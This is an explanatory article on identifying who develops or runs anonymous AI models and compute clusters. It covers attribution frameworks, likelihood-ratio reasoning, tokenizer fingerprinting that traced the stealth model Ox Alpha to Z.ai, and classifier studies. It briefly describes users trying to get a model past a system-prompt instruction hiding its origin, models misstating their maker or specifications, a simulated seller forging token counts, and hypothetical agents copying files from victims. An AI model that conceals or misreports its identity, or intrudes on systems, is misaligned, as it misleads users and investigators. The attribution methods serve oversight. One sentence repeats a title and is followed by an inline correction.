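# Identifying who runs an AI system or computing cluster that has been stripped of identifying marks

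## What it means to identify the operator, and what counts as evidence

Attribution means establishing, with a stated degree of confidence, who is behind a system or an act. With artificial intelligence, the question comes up in several forms. A chatbot appears on a public website under a code name, and no company admits to having made it. A firm discovers that a program spent the night moving through the firm's servers, choosing each step by itself. Customs officers open a crate of processors and find the serial numbers ground off. A satellite photograph shows a huge building with its own electricity substation and no sign at the gate. In each case someone has to work out who is responsible, often after the owner has tried to hide it.

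The language models behind chatbots process text as tokens, short pieces that are often a word or part of a word. A tokenizer splits the text into tokens, and model families often have their own tokenizers, so the same sentence may be 11 tokens in one model and 13 in another. Training sets a model's weights, the billions of learned numbers that turn incoming tokens into an answer. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Some developers keep their weights secret and sell access through a programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send text and receive an answer, normally under a registered account. Others publish the weights for anyone to download, and these models are called open-weight. An AI agent is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser, so that it can carry out a series of actions by itself. The heavy computation runs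 on AI chips, also known as GPUs, and a cluster is many of these chips networked to work as one computer.

### Developer, operator, host and sponsor

An AI system or computing cluster can be said to belong to any of four parties. The developer trained the model or designed the hardware. The operator runs the system and decides what to use it for. The host owns the computers the system runs on or the building that houses them. The sponsor, if there is one, directs or pays the operator.

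Suppose a company in France trains a model and publishes the weights. A programmer in Turkey downloads them, rents chips by the hour in a Malaysian data centre, and uses them to run an agent that copies files from a manufacturer. A rival manufacturer in Brazil is paying for this. An investigator who recognises the model by its phrasing can identify the French company, which may never have heard of the programmer. The network address leads to the data centre. The rental account leads to the programmer if the name on it is real, and identifying the Brazilian client will probably require records of a bank transfer or a batch of messages. A headline blaming a French AI for the theft would be accurate about the model but would mislead most readers about who was responsible.

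Researchers studying hacking made similar distinctions before AI agents were a concern. Lin's *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* (2016) distinguishes between the machine an attack came from, the person at the keyboard and the party ultimately responsible. In its hypothetical case, someone takes control of a US defence computer in San Francisco. The traffic comes from the computer of an 84-year-old woman in Arkansas, but a man in Greece has broken into her machine. He is a Chinese citizen and belongs to a Russian crime group whose head is a close friend of an officer in Russia's security service. Two weeks earlier, the officer had complained to his friend over dinner about some activity at a defence facility in San Francisco, but they did not discuss hacking. Even a perfect set of log files would not settle whether Russia is responsible, because that depends on how the officer's remark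 is interpreted.

Lin argues that whether an answer is useful depends on what the person asking wants to do with it. Finding the machine may be enough for a victim who needs the attack to stop, but a prosecutor needs to identify the person responsible.

AI agents complicate Lin's scheme by adding the developer and, very often, a vendor, which hosts a model and sells access to it. The vendor may be the developer or a firm that serves other people's open-weight models. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, describe how this splits the evidence. The victim sees what the agent did, which accounts it used and where its traffic came from. The vendor logs the model's inputs and outputs, with the time and the customer's account, but cannot see what the agent did in the outside world. Neither on its own can link the act to the account. The paper proposes placing a distinctive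 phrase, or a distinctive combination of topic and style, where the agent will read it, then asking the vendor to search its logs for a match within a narrow window of time. The method cannot identify an operator who runs the model on their own machines, because there is no vendor to ask.

Finding the operator does not establish what the operator intended. Chocron and colleagues give the example of a badly configured price-checking agent that overwhelms another company's service with requests. Its operator is responsible for deploying it but meant no harm.

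### What remains when the labels are gone

People who want to hide a system remove company names, account details, network addresses, serial numbers and shipping labels. They can also change what a model answers when a user asks who made it. That last mark is weak evidence even when nobody has touched it. *How to Count AIs* (2026) imagines *How to Count AIs* (2026)

*(Correction: the last sentence above repeats its title by mistake and should be deleted. The text continues here.)*

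*How to Count AIs* imagines network logs in which an intruding agent identifies itself as a version of Claude, and asks whether to conclude that Anthropic, which makes Claude, ordered the intrusion. The agent could just as easily have been working for another firm in the story.

Chocron and colleagues judge existing methods sufficient for individual incidents, since investigators can combine platform records, server logs, financial trails and legal orders. The process is slow because every case needs its own inquiry across several organisations. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) goes too far in describing an agent's actions as impossible to trace when its unknown user hides behind a proxy or shell company, or runs an open model that needs no account.

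*Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) gives the fullest catalogue of the traces hidden operators leave, drawn from published investigations of hacking. Investigators usually start with the technical set-up. An attacker may hijack a stranger's computer, rent a server or own one. Renting creates registration records at the provider, and an owned machine may reveal a location. Shared code can also link two operations, though it is weak evidence if many hackers use it. Researchers were reasonably certain that whoever wrote Stuxnet, the program that damaged Iranian centrifuges, also wrote a spying program called Duqu, because the two shared key modules that were not widely available.

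A network address may not be enough to identify the operator. Lin describes tracing an address to the internet provider and then, with a subpoena, to a subscriber's name. But the provider may have deleted its logs or may share one address among many customers, and the subscriber may not be the person who was typing.

An operator's working hours and language can also help identify them. According to a 2014 US indictment of five Chinese army officers, their control system checked for instructions only during Shanghai office hours, and stopped at lunchtime and at weekends. Kaspersky, a Russian security company, found Spanish slang in a spying program whose control servers were mostly outside the Spanish-speaking world. Rid and Buchanan warn that both working hours and language are easy to fake. Joe Saunders, who runs the security firm RunSafe, argues in IT Brew's *AI is complicating cyber attribution*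 that AI makes faking them even easier.

Even habits that aren't faked often fail to identify an operator. *From IOCs to Group Profiles* (2025) examined the behaviour that public databases record for known hacking groups. Adding further techniques and exploited vulnerabilities to the profiles still left 64% of the groups with no unique behaviour. A combination of common habits may narrow the list of candidates, but a single common habit seldom will.

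Investigators sometimes identify an operator through a person connected to it. In 2014 Nathaniel Hartley, a researcher at the security company CrowdStrike, used registration data to connect the online handle "cpyy" to a man named Chen Ping. He then found Chen's photo album, in which a folder called "office" held pictures of military hats and of a building that he matched to the Shanghai headquarters of a Chinese army unit. Rid and Buchanan find this convincing, though they report that other security companies are more sceptical of research into online personas.

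Rid and Buchanan point out that Syria could recognise raiding F-15s as Israeli from the type of aircraft and the flight path, without learning who the pilots were. A large cluster is more like the aircraft than like a hacker, because it needs a building, a power supply and chips that somebody sold, and its owner cannot move it to another country by changing a network address. Purchase orders, customs declarations and payments therefore matter more for hardware than for software.

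Human sources and intercepted messages can reveal facts that no machine records, such as who gave an order. In the Moonlight Maze case, uncovered in 1998, intruders were copying files from US government agencies. Investigators began with the digital traces, then drew on informants, intercepted communications, and old overhead photographs of suspected buildings, which they checked to see whether anyone had recently installed communications equipment. Together these sources tied the intrusions to the Russian government with reasonable certainty. Few companies could have done the same, which is one reason Rid and Buchanan expect capable states to do better at attribution than capable firms.

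### Weighing clues

Most of these traces fit more than one suspect, so the investigator has to judge how much weight to give each trace. The likelihood ratio measures this weight as how many times more probable the trace is if a given suspect is responsible than if that suspect is not.

Take an anonymous model and 20 companies that are equally likely to have made it. Company A starts with a probability of 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. Testers now notice that the model favours certain phrases. Suppose there is a 90% chance of seeing those phrases if A made the model, and a 10% chance if any of the others did. The likelihood ratio is 90 divided by 10, which is 9. The rule for updating is

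new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

so the odds for A become 9 to 19, and the probability is 9/28, or about 32%. People often expect something nearer 90%. They are confusing the chance of the clue if A is responsible with the chance that A is responsible given the clue. A is still more likely innocent than not, because there were 19 other companies and each had some chance of producing the same phrases.

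A second clue of the same strength, independent of the first, raises the odds to 81 to 19, which is 81%.

That result depends heavily on the clues being independent. Suppose the second clue is that the model gives A's name when a user asks who made it. A rival's model trained on text from A's chatbot might well have picked up both the phrases and the name. The second ratio therefore has to compare only models that already show the phrases. If 90% of such models from A would give A's name, and so would 60% of such models from other companies, the ratio is 1.5 and the probability rises to about 42%. If the name always comes with the phrases, the second clue adds nothing and the probability stays at 32%. Likewise, a second newspaper report adds nothing if it relies on the same anonymous official as the first.

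The calculation above uses a closed list of 20 companies, so their probabilities must add up to 100% even if the real maker is missing. In that case, the largest share goes to the listed company that most resembles the real maker, and more clues of the same kind only make the wrong answer look more certain.

An open list reserves some probability for a party nobody has thought of. Suppose that share is 20%, leaving 4% for each named company, and both of the original independent clues turn up. If the unknown party was no likelier than an ordinary suspect to produce them, A finishes at 77% and little has changed. But if the unknown party is a start-up that built its product on one of A's open-weight models, it would produce both clues as readily as A. A then drops to 16%, and "someone else" rises to 80%. The list of possible operators of an open-weight model is always open, because anybody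 with enough chips could be running it.

Rid and Buchanan would distrust this arithmetic, because they hold that no technical routine can "formalise, calculate, quantify, or fully automate attribution" and warn that formal models can hide a lack of insight. Their concern is reasonable, because nobody has measured the 90% and the 10% for most real clues, and an 81% calculated from guesses is also a guess. A rough calculation is still worth doing, since it exposes double counting and missing suspects, which are easy to overlook in a well-written report.

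### Confidence, accusation and verdict

The view that attribution is a matter of degree goes back to Rid and Buchanan's article. Much of the earlier debate had treated it as a problem that investigators either solved or failed to solve, with the trail ending at a forged address. In Rid and Buchanan's account, investigators can often use forensic traces to establish how an intruder got in. Establishing who was behind the intrusion, and why, requires more judgement, so uncertainty tends to grow as the questions become political. The result also depends on the investigators' skill and time, and on how careful the adversary was.

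The step from operator to sponsor is especially open to prejudice. Rid and Buchanan imagine Saudi investigators who discover that a few local Shia activists carried out the 2012 attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco. The investigators might be tempted to assume that Iran had ordered it, even if the evidence implicated only the activists.

Security companies now commonly grade their confidence in their conclusions. In Sophos' *Explanation of Confidence and Estimative Language*, which adapts a scale from US intelligence, "high confidence" means that a judgement rests on sound argument and consistent, good-quality reporting from several sources, with few gaps. Such a judgement can still be wrong. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, scores the reliability of a source separately from the credibility of each piece of evidence, since a reliable source can pass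 on bad information (Wilhoit and Falcone, *From clusters to actors*, 2025 talk).

Unit 42 also delays naming anyone. Its analysts first file related activity as a cluster, which they may later promote to a temporary group and only after that to a named actor. In one of its examples, two clusters shared phishing infrastructure and custom tools, which was enough to merge them into a temporary group but not to formally name it. Analysts can thus be fairly sure that the same people carried out two intrusions and still have little idea who they are.

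"Cannot attribute" is a valid result for the same reason. If a careful operator runs an open-weight model on rented machines, an investigator may be able to identify only the model and the data centre. Stopping there is better than choosing the most likely name from a list that may not contain the right one.

What investigators publish can also differ from what they believe. Claims Journal (2026) carried a Reuters report in February about a spying campaign that had broken into organisations in 37 countries. Two people familiar with the matter said that a draft by Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 had connected the hackers to Beijing, and that executives had the wording softened for fear of Chinese retaliation. The published version described a "state-aligned group that operates out of Asia". The company called any link between the wording and Chinese procurement rules speculative and false. The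 sources were anonymous, so the reason for the wording remains in dispute, but a reader who judged the technical evidence by the vague phrase could have been badly misled.

Governments have their own reasons to speak or keep quiet, and they often show little of their evidence. *Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations*, a 2023 study by the Berlin think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, found that only some official accusations mentioned evidence and few gave a level of confidence. The legal scholar Eichensehr (2020) argues that states making accusations should disclose enough evidence for others to check them.

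Criminal charges are a more formal way to accuse. Keitner's *Attribution by Indictment* counts more than a dozen US indictments since 2014 that implicated China, Iran, Russia or North Korea in malicious cyber activity, ten of them in 2018. Prosecutors still have to prove the charges if the defendant ever comes to court. A conviction of Lin's George would be a legal finding that he broke into the computer in San Francisco. International law has separate tests for whether Russia is responsible for what he did.

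## Ox Alpha: an anonymous model traced to Z.ai

Companies sometimes let the public try a new model under a code name before they announce it. These stealth releases give the company some free publicity and feedback from users who don't know whose model they are using. Many appear on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives customers access to hundreds of models through one API. *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (Xi, 2026) lists 20 stealth releases from nine companies in 2025 and 2026. Several people identified Ox Alpha's developer and published or dated their evidence before the company came forward, so their methods can be checked against the answer.

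### Six days in August

Ox Alpha appeared on OpenRouter on 20 August 2026, credited to "a third-party provider who has chosen to remain anonymous". The model was free and accepted text, images and video. Its context window, the amount of material it could take in at once, was 1,048,576 tokens. OpenCode, an open-source coding agent that also offered the model, told users that the provider could handle 100 trillion tokens a day, according to The Next Web's *A free AI model is winning over developers* (2026). OpenRouter's customers ran about 23 trillion tokens through it over six days. News Anyway's *Z.ai Ox Alpha Model's Secret Run Breaks OpenRouter Records* (2026) reports that this was 2.3 times the volume of the next biggest launch on OpenRouter.

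Customers had reason to want to know who the provider was, because under the terms on OpenRouter it kept their prompts and the model's answers, though not for training. Programmers were therefore giving their employers' code to a company they could not identify. The Next Web pointed out that European data protection law requires a contract with a named processor.

The favourite suspect was Z.ai, a Beijing company known in China as Zhipu, which makes the GLM family of models. In February it had tested GLM-5 on OpenRouter under the name "Pony Alpha". A competing analysis of the tokenizer pointed to Microsoft's MAI models. Other developers guessed Google, Xiaomi or DeepSeek, according to Politis' *Το μυστήριο του Ox Alpha*. By the weekend the analyst Andrew Curran thought people seemed "less sure of anything" than the night before.

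Developers had already found better evidence in Ox Alpha's token counts, which were the same as GLM-5.3's apart from a fixed surplus. On 22 August the website Explainx.ai reported a match on all 30 test strings and an error code, 1214, that also appears in GLM models. International Business Times Australia's *Mystery AI Model 'Ox Alpha' Draws Developers With Free Access* summarises both findings. Xi's full set of measurements, taken on 23 August, pointed to the GLM-5.3 line.

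The research firm CTGT published its own fingerprint the next day. According to The Next Web's *The stealth model that beat DeepSeek belongs to Zhipu*, CTGT found that Ox Alpha matched the GLM tokenizer on all 11 strings tested, including Thai, Korean, Arabic and emoji. Ox Alpha also accepted a maximum temperature of exactly 1.0 (temperature sets how random a model's word choices are). That limit fits Z.ai's documented range and rules out Google, OpenAI and xAI. A faulty request returned the same error about incorrect role information that Z.ai's servers give.

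CTGT also tested Ox Alpha for political censorship. The model answered questions about Xinjiang and Taiwan much as an American model would, but CTGT could not statistically distinguish its answers about Xi Jinping himself from those of DeepSeek V4 Flash. That similarity is decent evidence of a Chinese developer, but it does very little to show whether that developer is Z.ai or DeepSeek.

Z.ai confirmed on 26 August that it had built Ox Alpha, and renamed it GLM-5.3-Flash, as Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026) reported. It published the weights the same day. Z.ai was therefore both the developer and the operator. The host is less clear, because Z.ai said only that all the traffic had run on Chinese AI chips, not whose data centre they were in. Once the weights were public, the same fingerprint on another service would no longer point to Z.ai as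 the operator.

### What a marketplace can hide

OpenRouter's staff have described how they disguise a provider. In 2025 OpenAI offered them an unreleased model to trial, and they had about 24 hours to remove anything that would identify the company. Roo Code's *We Shipped a Stealth Model in 24 Hours Without Leaking the Provider* (2025) lists the clues they worried about. Every company's servers report errors in their own format, so the staff rewrote the error messages. They also replaced the identifier attached to each reply, because OpenAI's identifiers begin with a recognisable prefix.

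Users identified OpenAI anyway from how the model split text into tokens and the format of its calls to outside tools, and they posted their findings on Twitter. OpenRouter's staff had expected this and only needed the disguise to hold up reasonably well for a two-week trial.

Token counts are hard to hide because a marketplace normally reports them with each reply and bills customers of paid models by the token. A marketplace could falsify the counts, but those for Ox Alpha were genuine. The disguise was also weaker than OpenAI's because users could recognise Z.ai's error messages. According to Politis, one developer deliberately sent a faulty request and received details of the internal connection between the model and its servers, which pointed to Z.ai.

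### Asking the model

The obvious test is to ask the model who made it. CTGT found that Ox Alpha's system prompt, hidden text that the provider places before every conversation, told it not to reveal anything about its origin. Xi reports that about 300 attempts by users to get around this instruction produced no credible answer. DEJAN's *Ox Alpha is GLM* disputes this, reporting that the model eventually identified itself as GLM, made by Z.ai.

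DEJAN's answer was correct, but relying on it alone would have been risky. Xi notes that copies of GLM models running on people's own machines have called themselves Claude. A provider can also supply or suppress a name with a sentence of hidden instructions. After Z.ai's announcement, Xi put the same questions to the public version, which was the same model with different instructions from the provider, and it readily identified itself as Z.ai's GLM.

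Models' descriptions of their own specifications are also unreliable. In a response to Xi, GLM-5.3-Flash gave its context window as 128,000 tokens, about a tenth of the true figure.

### Matching the settings

Xi, an independent researcher in Beijing, proposes a four-stage procedure that relies as little as possible on the model's cooperation. The investigator recovers the settings the model had at launch, looks for other models with the same settings, compares tokenizers, and finally checks behaviour.

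The launch settings come from old copies of the model's page in the Internet Archive. They include the context window, maximum answer length, accepted input types and whether users can control the model's reasoning. Old copies matter because companies change these settings. Polaris Alpha, a stealth model that turned out to be OpenAI's GPT-5.1, launched with a window of 262,144 tokens, while the official figure for GPT-5.1 is 400,000. When Xi first compared seven past stealth models with the models on sale at the time of the study, only one matched exactly, but five matched when compared with specifications from their own launch dates.

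Xi records a similar change for Ox Alpha, from 1,048,576 tokens in the preview to 1,310,720 in the finished product. News Anyway gives 1,048,576 for the finished product as well, citing the description Z.ai published with the weights. The larger figure may therefore apply only to particular listings, so it is weak evidence that the model itself changed.

Xi searched the catalogue by filtering the 422 models listed on OpenRouter on 23 August, one setting at a time. Forty-eight had Ox Alpha's context window, and six of these had its 131,072-token limit on answer length. Three of the six made reasoning compulsory and set it to maximum effort by default, and only one of those accepted text, images and video.

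The list narrowed from 422 models to one, but that one was apparently Ox Alpha itself. Xi names the last three as Ox Alpha, GLM-5.3 and an entry called "glm-latest", and mentions that Ox Alpha's public counterpart did not advertise video input. The useful result came a step earlier, when every model left except Ox Alpha was a GLM. Xi carried all six forward to the tokenizer test because a listing may not yet show everything a model can do.

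The search could also return only models in the catalogue. GLM-5.3-Flash was not listed there under its own name, so the search could at best find a close relative.

### The tokenizer test

In *Identifying Pony Alpha*, a developer who blogs as davedean (2026) explains how to recognise a model's tokenizer from outside. One tokenizer might have a single token for "elephant", while another splits the word into four. A tester can send the model "hello", then "hello elephant", and compare the reported token counts. An increase of one suggests the first tokenizer, and an increase of four suggests the second.

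Davedean tried 17 strings on Pony Alpha and compared the token counts with those from four published tokenizers. GLM-4's matched on 16. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the unrelated tokenizers from Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama matched on 10 or 11. Six of the strings, including "Hello, world!", had the same count under all four tokenizers, so they couldn't help distinguish between them. Most of the evidence came from a few unusual strings. The digits 123456789012345 took nine tokens in Pony Alpha and GLM-4, but 15 in Qwen's tokenizer and five in the other two.

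Pony Alpha's only mismatch with GLM-4 was a row of emoji. Davedean correctly took this as a sign that the model was a newer GLM with an updated tokenizer, although a mismatch would normally be evidence against a link.

Xi's version of the test deals with the hidden text. The count that a service reports includes the system prompt, whose length the investigator doesn't know:

reported count = tokens in the hidden text + tokens in the user's text

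If two services use the same tokenizer, the user's text adds the same number of tokens to both counts. Subtracting one count from the other leaves only the difference in length between the two hidden texts, which should stay the same whatever the user sends.

Each of three prompts came to 75 more tokens on Ox Alpha than on the released GLM-5.3-Flash. A short question about identity came to 102 tokens on Ox Alpha and 27 on GLM-5.3-Flash, a long Chinese text to 198 and 123, and a long English text to 197 and 122. Ox Alpha's input evidently included 75 more tokens of hidden text, and the instruction to conceal its origin probably accounts for some or all of them.

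GLM-5.3-Flash was not yet public on 23 August, so Xi compared Ox Alpha with models that were. The main set had 20 texts, some short and some long.

| Model compared with Ox Alpha | Difference on short prompts | Difference across the full set |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.2 | 75 | 75 |
| Step 3.7 Flash | 75 | 69 to 77 |
| Hy3 | 72 | 68 to 77 |
| Kimi K3 | 2 or 4 | −1 to 5 |

An investigator who used only short prompts would have accepted all five models, three of them wrongly. Step 3.7 Flash produced the same difference of 75 as the real family. Short prompts consist mostly of common words, which many tokenizers treat alike, so longer texts are more likely to produce different token counts. Xi therefore accepts a match only if the difference stays exactly the same on short texts, a long Chinese text and a long English one. The full set also ruled out models from the Ernie, Qwen and MiMo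 lines. Because MiMo is Xiaomi's, this counted against the Xiaomi theory.

In a separate run of 16 texts, Ox Alpha's token count for one English text was 105 the first time and 20 when Xi sent it again. Xi discards any text on which the anonymous model gives unstable counts, and the difference from GLM was 75 on the remaining 15. This rule is sensible as long as the investigator applies it before checking which suspects match. Otherwise, the investigator could easily discard texts that contradict a favoured theory.

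A shared tokenizer should produce a constant difference, but a constant difference doesn't prove that the tokenizer is shared. Two different tokenizers could agree on every text in the set, though Xi saw no case of this once the set included long texts. The test also can't distinguish GLM-5.2 from GLM-5.3, since both gave 75. Xi based the case for the 5.3 line on the catalogue settings.

### How well the protocol did

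The behavioural checks come last because Xi trusts them least. They cover the model's knowledge of recent events, its handling of images and sound, its errors and its response to reasoning controls. Ox Alpha's handling of images and video fitted a GLM, but the knowledge test was misleading. Shrey, another investigator, had sent the model more than 600 requests and was the first to report the constant token difference. Shrey's knowledge tests suggested the older GLM-5, while the settings suggested GLM-5.3. Z.ai's announcement supported the evidence from the settings, and Xi then moved knowledge tests further down the ranking.

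Xi correctly identified the developer and the version line. The protocol did not predict the variant, "Flash", which had a new internal design despite its familiar tokenizer. Xi did not deposit a public, time-stamped prediction on 23 August, so the claim to have identified the developer first depends on dated measurement files that Xi kept, which are weaker evidence than the analyses published the same week. On 27 August, the day after the announcement, Xi repeated four of the texts on the public model, both through OpenRouter and directly from Z.ai, and got 75 every time. The audit takes about a hundred requests and would cost a few cents at normal prices.

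Ox Alpha is the only case in which Xi ran the full procedure on an unknown model and later learned who had developed it. The paper also reports on ten earlier releases whose developers are known. The launch settings matched the official specifications for seven of them, were off by about 0.1% for two, and matched in part for the tenth, Polaris Alpha. None pointed to the wrong company.

Xi says this sample measures whether companies list honest settings for their stealth models, so its 90% result is not a success rate for identifying models. Xi already knew who had made all ten, and for most of them the platform's own page had named the real model. The sample also leaves out any release without an archived page or a known developer, so it probably over-represents companies that were not trying hard to hide.

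The protocol allows "cannot attribute" as an answer, and Xi gave that answer for a model called Aurora, whose 128,000-token window was too common to help identify it. When Xi examined Big Pickle, a stealth model on OpenCode, in August 2026, it had gone unclaimed since November 2025. Xi inferred from its settings, with low to medium confidence, that it was GLM-5 or GLM-5.1. Xi could not run the tokenizer test because OpenCode did not supply usable token counts.

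A dishonest seller is harder to catch. Xi simulated one that advertised GLM-5.3 but served Kimi and falsified the token counts to match GLM's. The tokenizer test found a perfect match with GLM. Only the behavioural check exposed the swap, because the model identified itself as Kimi, from Moonshot AI. That check depends on the model identifying itself correctly, and an operator willing to forge token counts could also add an instruction like the one that kept Ox Alpha from revealing its identity.

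### A less flattering trial of token counts

Chen (2026), in *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage*, tested the same kind of evidence more strictly. Chen took 24 pairs of models, half from the same family and half from different families, and divided them equally between a development set and a holdout set. Each pair received 30 texts three times. A pair's score was the share of texts that gave its most common difference in token count, so two models whose token counts always differed by 75 would score 1.

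The method separated the development set perfectly, with every same-family pair scoring at least 0.79 and no other pair scoring above 0.53. Chen fixed the threshold at 0.725 before looking at the holdout set, so that the holdout results could not influence it.

Chen could score only 6 of the 12 holdout pairs (50% coverage). The others could not be scored because some services limited how fast Chen could send requests, some of Google's Gemini models answered without giving a token count, and in one case the account's data policy blocked access. Chen recorded these pairs as uninformative rather than as mismatches. Four of the six scored pairs each came from a single family, and the method recognised two of them (50% sensitivity). It also correctly classified both different-family pairs.

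The two pairs it missed were two Qwen 3.8 models, with a score of 0.54, and two versions of DeepSeek V4, with 0.43. Developers can change a tokenizer between sister models or wrap requests differently in a version that handles images, but Chen could not tell which of these explained the misses.

With only six pairs, the percentages are very rough. The 95% interval for the sensitivity runs from 15% to 85%, and two different-family pairs are far too few to estimate how often the method would point to the wrong developer. Even so, the misses matter for anyone using token counts to rule out a suspect. Taken at face value, the figures mean that a mismatch is half as likely between models from the same family as between models from different families. That is a likelihood ratio of 0.5, so a mismatch only halves the odds on a suspect.

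Chen's results do not undermine the finding about Ox Alpha. GLM-5.3-Flash and GLM-5.2 were one of the development pairs and scored a perfect 1 in all three rounds. Xi's requirement that every text agree is also much stricter than Chen's dividing line, which makes false matches less likely and missed relatives more likely. However, the holdout result shows that a tokenizer mismatch does not prove that two models come from different developers.

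### Shared tokenizers and shared servers

According to Chen, a match establishes a shared "tokenization and request-wrapping stack". It does not establish common ancestry, still less a common owner, because anyone can copy a tokenizer file. GLM-5.2's weights were already public in August, so a start-up could have trained its own product on top of them and kept the tokenizer. That product would have passed Xi's test against the GLM family just as Ox Alpha did.

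Error messages come from the software on the server, so they help identify its operator rather than the model's developer. Z.ai's unusual error message about roles suggested that Z.ai was handling the requests, but a customer running its own model on Z.ai's servers might have produced the same message. Du, who studied Ox Alpha's writing style, also favoured the GLM-5.3 line but warned that style could not separate the underlying model from later training, a system prompt or shared serving software. Classifiers that identify a model from its answers have the same problem.

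The case for Z.ai was good because neither the start-up nor the customer explains the whole record well. GLM-5.3's weights were not yet public, so an outsider could not have built on the version whose settings matched. The provider also had an enormous amount of computing to give away, and Z.ai had run the same kind of anonymous trial six months earlier. Still, before 26 August the operator's identity was an inference from this evidence, and the token counts had identified only a family of models.

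OpenRouter is also shared infrastructure, so two models released under its own account may come from different companies. In March, Intelligibberish's *Hunter and Healer Alpha* (2026) suggested that a new stealth model, Hunter Alpha, might be Zhipu's as well because the account behind Pony Alpha had released it. Both models carried OpenRouter's name as a prefix, so the account they shared was the marketplace's.

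### Hunter Alpha and the DeepSeek theory

Most of the speculation about Hunter Alpha concerned a different company, DeepSeek. The model appeared on OpenRouter on 11 March 2026, when developers were waiting for DeepSeek's V4. A week later, Baptista (2026) set out the case for DeepSeek in a Reuters article, *A mystery AI model has developers buzzing*. In Reuters' tests the chatbot described itself as "a Chinese AI model primarily trained in Chinese" but declined to name its developer. It said its training data ended in May 2025, the same month DeepSeek's own chatbot gave. Hunter Alpha's profile page listed a trillion parameters and a context window of up to a million tokens, as Chinese media expected of V4.

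Daniel Dewhurst, an AI engineer, thought the model's reasoning style was the strongest clue because it "is hard to disguise and tends to reflect how a model was trained".

The same day, Xiaomi, which makes phones and electric cars, announced that the model was its own. It describes Hunter Alpha as "an early internal test build of MiMo-V2-Pro", and OpenRouter's *Hunter Alpha* page now gives the same description.

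The clues were mostly sound. MiMo-V2-Pro does have over a trillion parameters and a million-token window. The mistake was to conclude that the model was DeepSeek's because it looked as DeepSeek's model would, without considering how many other companies' models would look the same. Nearly any Chinese developer's chatbot might call itself a Chinese model trained mainly in Chinese, so the likelihood ratio for that remark is close to 1. A million-token window was not rare either, at least by August, when 48 of the 422 models in OpenRouter's catalogue had a window exactly the same size as Hunter Alpha's. The specifications of V4 were rumours, so the model matched only what people expected DeepSeek to do.

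The knowledge cutoff was weaker evidence than it looked. The date came from the model's own description of itself, and several companies could easily have stopped collecting data in the same month. The date may not even have favoured V4, because a new generation of model often has more recent training data than the one it replaces. If Ox Alpha was V4, a cutoff identical to that of DeepSeek's existing chatbot was arguably a little surprising.

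The similarity in reasoning style may have reflected a real connection. The Standard's *Mystery AI model suspected to be DeepSeek V4* reports that Luo Fuli, who runs Xiaomi's model team, used to work at DeepSeek and helped build its R1 reasoning model. Researchers can take training methods with them when they change employers. Nobody has shown that Luo did, but it would explain why an experienced engineer saw a resemblance.

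Umur Ozkul, who runs independent benchmark tests and was one of the people Baptista interviewed, correctly thought Hunter Alpha was "likely" not V4, because its handling of tokens and its apparent design differed from DeepSeek's existing systems. Chen's later results suggest that Ozkul was right to be cautious, since two versions of V4 did not match each other.

Hunter Alpha is one of the seven exact matches in Xi's sample because its listed context window agreed with Xiaomi's official figure. The same accurate listing had encouraged people to attribute the model to DeepSeek.

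Some writers missed the correction. In August, the newsletter article *What we know about preview model Ox Alpha* still described Hunter Alpha as the debut of DeepSeek V4 and gave that as a reason to suspect that DeepSeek had also made Ox Alpha.

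## Experiments in naming a model from its answers

The engineer who thought Hunter Alpha's reasoning style pointed to DeepSeek couldn't know how often such an impression is right. Several research groups have measured how often a model can be identified from its answers. They train classifiers, programs that sort examples into categories, on answers from known models, and then count how often the classifier names a model correctly. These are black-box methods, like the tokenizer test that exposed Ox Alpha, but most work from the words of an answer and don't need accurate token counts.

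### How a classifier learns the differences

To identify a model with a classifier, researchers choose questions, put them to known models, train a program on how the answers differ, and use it to score the unknown system's answers. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) did this in *LLMmap* for chatbots inside other companies' products, where an outsider cannot see the system prompt or settings.

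A question helps identify a model only if different models answer it differently and each model answers it consistently. Many questions fail one of these tests, and *AdaptPrint* (Li, Zhang and Meng, 2026) gives an example of each failure. A single model writes a different romantic poem each time it is asked for one, while nearly every model gives the same answer when asked who won the 1921 Nobel Prize in Physics.

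LLMmap's questions include some about the model itself, such as the size of its training set. Models often make up the figure, but different versions tend to give different figures, so a false answer can be as useful as a true one for identifying the model. The names models gave for themselves were again unreliable. For example, Alibaba's Qwen2-7B named DeepMind.

The classifier converts each question and answer into lists of numbers, with similar texts getting similar numbers, and combines eight question-answer pairs into one fingerprint. In the version that *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) reproduced, the fingerprint has 384 numbers, and the best guess is the known model with the closest fingerprint.

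LLMmap used eight questions to pick the right model from a list of 42 more than 95% of the time, compared with about 2% for guessing. That version can only name models on its list. Pasquini and colleagues also built an open version that can store fingerprints for models outside its training data, so an investigator can add models later.

### Linking two bots to one operator

Some of LLMmap's questions resemble attempts to hack a chatbot, so a filter or a watchful operator could notice them. White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents*, tested whether ordinary conversation is enough. They had a small Qwen model, the "detective", chat with 240 bots about 70 topics, many in customer support. Each bot combined one of 40 system prompts with one of six models: OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-nano, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B,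 and the detective's own Qwen model. Half of the prompts were originals, and the rest were shortened or reworded versions of five of those originals. This produced 240,000 transcripts, about a thousand per bot.

The classifier for naming the underlying model was fairly simple. It assigned weights to message length and to how often words, short runs of letters and punctuation marks appeared. From a few turns of conversation, it identified the right model 98% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. It also distinguished GPT-OSS-20B from the larger GPT-OSS model 95% of the time. However, it had to choose among only six models and was trained on tens of thousands of examples of each.

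The model's name does little to identify a bot's operator, because anyone can rent GPT-4o-mini or download Llama. The system prompt is better evidence, because the operator normally writes it and keeps it private. If two scam bots on different websites have the same system prompt, the same people may well have set up both.

White and colleagues also used the first method to identify system prompts, but with less success. It distinguished between two known prompts with 91% accuracy on average, but its best accuracy with many prompts was about 63%. The method also needs roughly a thousand labelled conversations for each bot, which an investigator facing a new scam does not have.

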